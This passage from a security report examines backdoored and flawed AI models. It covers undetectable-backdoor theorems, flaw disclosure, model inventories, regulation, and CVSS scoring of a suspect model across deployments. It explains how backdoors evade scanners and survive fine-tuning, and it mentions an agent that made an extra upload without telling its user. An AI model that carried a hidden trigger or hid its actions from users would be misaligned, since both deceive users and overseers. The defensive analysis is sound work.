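According to the second theorem, for some models a tester could have all the weights and training data and still be unable to distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The attacker runs the standard training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To detect this, the tester would have to solve a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. In one version of the proof, that problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, and in another it is finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data.

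This theorem covers far fewer models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Large language models have many layers, and their weights come from long training. Later researchers extended the result to language models, but their proof relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Khilar describes two further extensions, one to pretrained image models and one to a class of deep networks. The second holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power.

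### What the theorems mean for scanners

The theorems rule out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor, but scanners may still catch the ones attackers plant in practice. The 36 models that Microsoft's scanner detected had ordinary backdoors, made by fine-tuning on examples. Attackers may keep using such simple methods as long as few users scan for backdoors.

The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights, as a dishonest publisher of a model could. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web has to rely on the developer's own training to learn the backdoor from examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that any backdoor a model can learn this way is also simple enough to reconstruct from its weights. If this is right, the theorems have little bearing on poisoned web data. But the argument shows only that reconstruction is possible in principle, and no one has yet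 read a trigger from the weights of a very large model this way.

The second theorem also limits what the proofs of training that Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss can guarantee. A developer could prove that the right program ran on the right data and still deliver a backdoored model, because the attack changes only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say that a verifier must supply those numbers or confirm that the developer generated them honestly.

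They also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One is to train the model a little more, but they showed that signature-based backdoors can survive this. Another is to add random noise to each input, so that the attacker's small change no longer has its exact effect. This works only if the user knows roughly how large that change can be. An attacker who knows what noise the user will add can design a change that survives it, and adding much more noise could make the model useless for ordinary inputs.

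## Assessing, reporting and repairing flaws in models

When somebody finds a flaw in a software library, its users have to learn about it, judge how serious it is, work out whether it affects them, and install a fix. Developers have a shared routine for this, and the flaw in the Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run code went through every step.

The first step was to give the flaw an identifier, CVE-2026-4372. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a voluntary international program that catalogs publicly known flaws and authorizes organizations to assign these identifiers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), an identifier lets people be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability.

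The flaw in Transformers also got a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) lists the factors in version 3.1 of this system, including how an attacker reaches a flaw, what access the attack requires, and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Users knew which releases of Transformers had the flaw, so a company with a software bill of materials could search it for those releases and replace them with the corrected one.

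The process has weaknesses even for libraries. The record for this flaw appeared almost three months after the fix. Speakers at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July pointed out that a CVE record does not show which flaws an organization should fix first, and that inconsistent names make it hard to match a flawed component to the products that contain it. But it is usually possible to establish definitively whether a given release contains the faulty lines.

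### Whether a behavior counts as a flaw

Deciding whether a model's behaviour is a flaw can be difficult. In CrowdStrike's tests, 27.2% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Tibet were vulnerable, compared with 19% of those it wrote without political context. Every language model writes some vulnerable code, so a researcher reporting this would have to explain why a rate of 27.2% is a flaw when 19% is not.

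*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes calling any unexpected behavior a flaw if it falls outside the intent and scope that the developer defined. This would cover R1's behavior only if DeepSeek had defined what R1 was supposed to do in such cases, and a developer who promised less would have fewer flaws under this definition.

The CVE program uses a narrower definition, under which a vulnerability must violate a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Minutes published by the CVE Program (2023) give "a model training issue" as an example of something that is not a vulnerability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for leaving models out:

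1. A CVE identifier is useful when it helps people find and fix one particular weakness.
2. Most attacks on models exploit either normal behavior, such as memorization, or an application that gives outsiders too much access to the model.
3. Any model is open to these attacks, so an identifier for one model would only repeat what is true of all of them.
4. The identifier should therefore go to the framework or application, where somebody can make a correction.

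NVIDIA compares this to an application that passes untrusted text to a database as a command. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for deliberately backdoored weights, because they are in a specific file that people can track. Even then, it often prefers checks on the model's origin.

The argument is convincing for weaknesses that all models share, but less so for R1, because the Western models that CrowdStrike tested behaved differently and a developer who knew about the problem could choose another model. NVIDIA also has an interest in the outcome, since it publishes models and has agreed to buy the largest hub. But its conclusion is not unusual. A working group of the CVE program has drafted a guide to when flaws in AI products should get identifiers, and according to minutes of the CVE Board, the group thinks most problems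 arise in applications.

Alternatives exist, but they are small or new. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts reports of flaws in models and datasets. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a web form that anyone can use to report an AI flaw. The form produces a standardized report and can send it to developers, hubs, government agencies and incident databases. This could save researchers from finding the right contact at each company, but the recipients still have to decide whether the behavior needs correcting.

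### What component inventories record

If everyone agreed that R1 had a flaw, users would need a list of affected models. R1-distill-llama-70B would be on it, because CrowdStrike often measured even stronger biases there than in R1, but nobody has tested most of the other models made from R1. CSET's *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, recommends that reports about machine-learning flaws include a working attack. Users often adapt these systems and may be unable to tell whether their version is affected without trying the attack on it.

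An inventory that recorded each model's ancestry would at least show which models to test. The two main formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers considered 103 possible fields for SPDX and adopted 36, which cover matters such as training, known biases, limitations and data collection. The group postponed fields for configuration and deployment because the information was hard to capture. Those fields would help people judge how severe a flaw is, since they could show what a company lets the model do.

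A format is only useful if people fill it in. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, nearly all those with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The tool also scores each inventory for completeness, and the average score was 54 out of 100.

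| Information | Share of inventories |
|---|---|
| Name, version and download location | 99.99% or more |
| License | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The zeros probably reflect the tool's limits more than publishers' omissions. Model cards usually discuss intended uses, so a field that is empty in all 97,940 inventories suggests that the tool does not extract this information. The other figures measure only whether a field has content, so a false dataset name counts the same as a true one.

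In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI inventories. The list includes a hash of the model, the models it came from, the origin of each dataset, and a link to known vulnerabilities. The group considered adding a separate element for the system's level of autonomy, which it said could help people assess the damage from a compromise, but decided against it. It warned that an inventory does not protect anyone unless organizations connect it to tools that search for vulnerabilities.

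### Flagged models in other people's software

Nguyen and colleagues examined what happens after someone flags a model. They started with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had marked as unsafe in its public database by January 2026, then searched for the models' names elsewhere.

| Where they searched | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
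| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One sentiment classification model appeared in all four places. It had more than 655,000 downloads, 449 repositories that referred to it, and 24 derivatives. Only four of the derivatives used safetensors, and the others kept the older PyTorch format in which the flagged problem occurs.

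Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, to learn how developers use such models. They converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and searched for structures that recurred around a flagged model's name. They found four patterns: developers passed the name directly to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or made the loading depend on a condition. The conditions only selected a model or checked whether a copy was already on the machine. None of the patterns included a check of a hash or the publisher's identity.

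Nguyen and colleagues describe these counts as potential exposure, not confirmed exploitation. Scanners produce many false alarms, so a flagged model may be harmless. A program may also mention a model without ever loading it, or may load a safe copy from the same repository. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 occurrences, was one Hugging Face made for testing software. The counts may also miss some uses, because a search for exact names can't find a name that a program assembles while running.

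A closer analysis of 289 of the models found 554 places where code loaded a model, 553 of which met the researchers' conditions for the flagged vulnerability. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or disabled an available safeguard. But omitting a safeguard is not always dangerous, because recent versions of PyTorch use the restricted loader by default.

None of the 289 models had a flagged backdoor. Their problems were in the code that runs when a program loads or uses the model, where established methods work fairly well. Tools such as `npm audit` and `pip-audit` warn developers about libraries with known flaws. A similar tool could warn them about flagged models, but the study found none in common use. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 had flags of their own, but many of the others may never have been scanned, so the study can't show how often derivatives inherit a flaw.

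### Correcting and recalling a model

The difficulty of a repair depends on which part of the release is flawed. Maintainers can patch a loading library, and users can restore an original chat template or convert a pickle file to safetensors. R1's tendency to write insecure code cannot be fixed in these ways. DeepSeek could train the model further on examples of secure code for the affected subjects, but this might change other behavior and might not fully remove the tendency.

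Testing the correction would also take more work. After patching a library, a developer can usually repeat the attack and see whether it fails. With R1, the developer would have to compare two rates of vulnerable code, p₁ = 0.272 and p₂ = 0.19. The usual formula for the number of programs per group, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

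n ≈ 7.84 × (0.198 + 0.154) / 0.082² ≈ 410

The developer would therefore need about 410 programs for Tibet and 410 without political context. If the correction had removed only half the effect, detecting the remaining half would take almost four times as many programs. Each additional subject would need its own test.

Correcting a model does not correct the derivatives already made from it. A program that depends on a library can usually adopt the new version with an update, but the maker of a derivative has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights. LoRA makes this easier because the maker can attach the separate additional matrices to the new base model. However, those matrices were fitted to the old weights, so the combination needs testing again. Volunteers would also have to remake every quantized copy.

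A hub can withdraw a dangerous model from its site, as Hugging Face did with the malicious templates found in November, but it can't delete copies elsewhere. One of those files was still available from Ollama. Package registries can't remove packages from users' computers either, but their audit tools can warn users that an installed version is dangerous. A warning on a model's web page will not reach a company whose server downloaded the model last year.

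### Official guidance and legal responsibility

Current guidance relies heavily on inventories and checks before use. In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from other countries updated their general recommendations in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), whose new elements include a hash and a license for each component. The G7 list adds details specific to AI. Both are voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the G7 list may help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act.

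In its 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI, the US standards institute NIST tells organizations to verify the integrity and origin of a model they acquire, and to scan and test it before use. This is sensible advice, but users can only partly verify the origin of most open-weight models, and a clean scan proves little about the weights. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications includes poisoning, supply-chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. A company can correct excessive agency without knowing anything about the model's training.

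Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer who builds an open-weight model into commercial software is responsible for the security of the whole product, including components made by others. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to give a first warning once they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From December 11, 2027, they must also provide security updates and keep an inventory of components. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has published a technical guideline on such inventories to help manufacturers prepare.

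People who publish free and open-source software outside a commercial activity do not have a manufacturer's duties under the Act. Foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as maintaining a security policy. It is uncertain how these rules apply to model weights. The Act defines software as computer code, and free and open-source software as having openly shared source code. A bare file of weights may not meet the first definition, and an open-weight model without its training code may not meet the second. The Act applies more clearly once the model is part of a product, because it defines a vulnerability as any weakness in the product that a cyber threat can exploit. A backdoor would seem to fit that definition, whether or not it could get a CVE identifier.

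The AI Act assigns duties according to each company's role. Developers of general-purpose models must normally document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers are exempt if they release a model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them against attacks, protect them and report serious incidents, whatever the license.

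A company that supplies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, will have to protect it against poisoned data and models, even if the system uses open-source components. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Once these rules apply, a company may be responsible for a backdoor that it has no reliable way to find, in a model whose developer did not have to give it any technical documentation.

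### Scoring one suspect model in different uses

If a scanner flags a company's model and nobody can confirm or rule out a backdoor, the severity of the problem depends on what the company lets the model do. The problem is less severe if the model summarizes documents on a computer with no network connection than if it is an agent that reads bug reports from the public and runs commands on a machine that holds the company's cloud credentials.

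When the damage stays within one system, CVSS 3.1 calculates

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

and adds the two, up to a maximum of 10, rounding up to one decimal place. V is 0.85 if the attack arrives over a network and 0.55 if somebody has to open a file locally. K is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for one that depends on circumstances beyond the attacker's control. P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account. U is 0.85 if nobody else has to act and 0.62 if somebody does. C, I and A represent the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high.

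For the summarizer, an employee has to open a document that contains the trigger, and the result is a misleading summary:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 + 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.83 + 1.41 = 3.24, or 3.3 after rounding up from the unrounded sum

For the agent, anyone can submit a bug report with the trigger, and the agent could steal, alter or delete nearly everything it can reach:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 + 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, or 9.8

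The table adds three safer versions of the agent. "Isolated" means the agent has no credentials, can't open outgoing connections, and can edit only a copy of the company's code.

| Use of the same model | Score |
|---|---|
| Offline summarizer | 3.3 |
| Agent with credentials, no approval | 9.8 |
| Agent with credentials, a person approves each command | 8.8 |
| Isolated agent, no approval | 5.3 |
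| Isolated agent, a person approves each command | 4.3 |

Isolation lowers the score much more than approval does, because it limits what a malicious command can achieve. With approval alone, an agent with credentials can still do just as much damage if a tired engineer approves the wrong command. The approval prompt also has to show the actual commands, since the agent in *SilentCall* made an extra upload without mentioning it to the user.

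These ratings involve judgment. A backdoor that works only half the time might count as a more difficult attack, which would lower the unrestricted agent's score from 9.8 to 8.1. *CORTEX* (2025) cites earlier research on the limits of CVSS for systems whose behavior changes or is not deterministic. The scores also assume that the backdoor exists, so the company has to consider separately how likely that is. A published score for a library flaw gives all users a common starting point to adjust to local conditions, but a single published score for this model would be badly wrong for at least one of its uses.

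Isolation also doesn't stop a model from producing false information. If a doctor relied on the offline summaries to choose a treatment, the harm to integrity would be high, and the score would rise from 3.3 to 5.5. An isolated coding agent can write a subtle vulnerability into its copy of the code, and the vulnerability will run outside the isolated environment once the company accepts that code into its product. An engineer therefore has to review the agent's work as carefully as code from a stranger.
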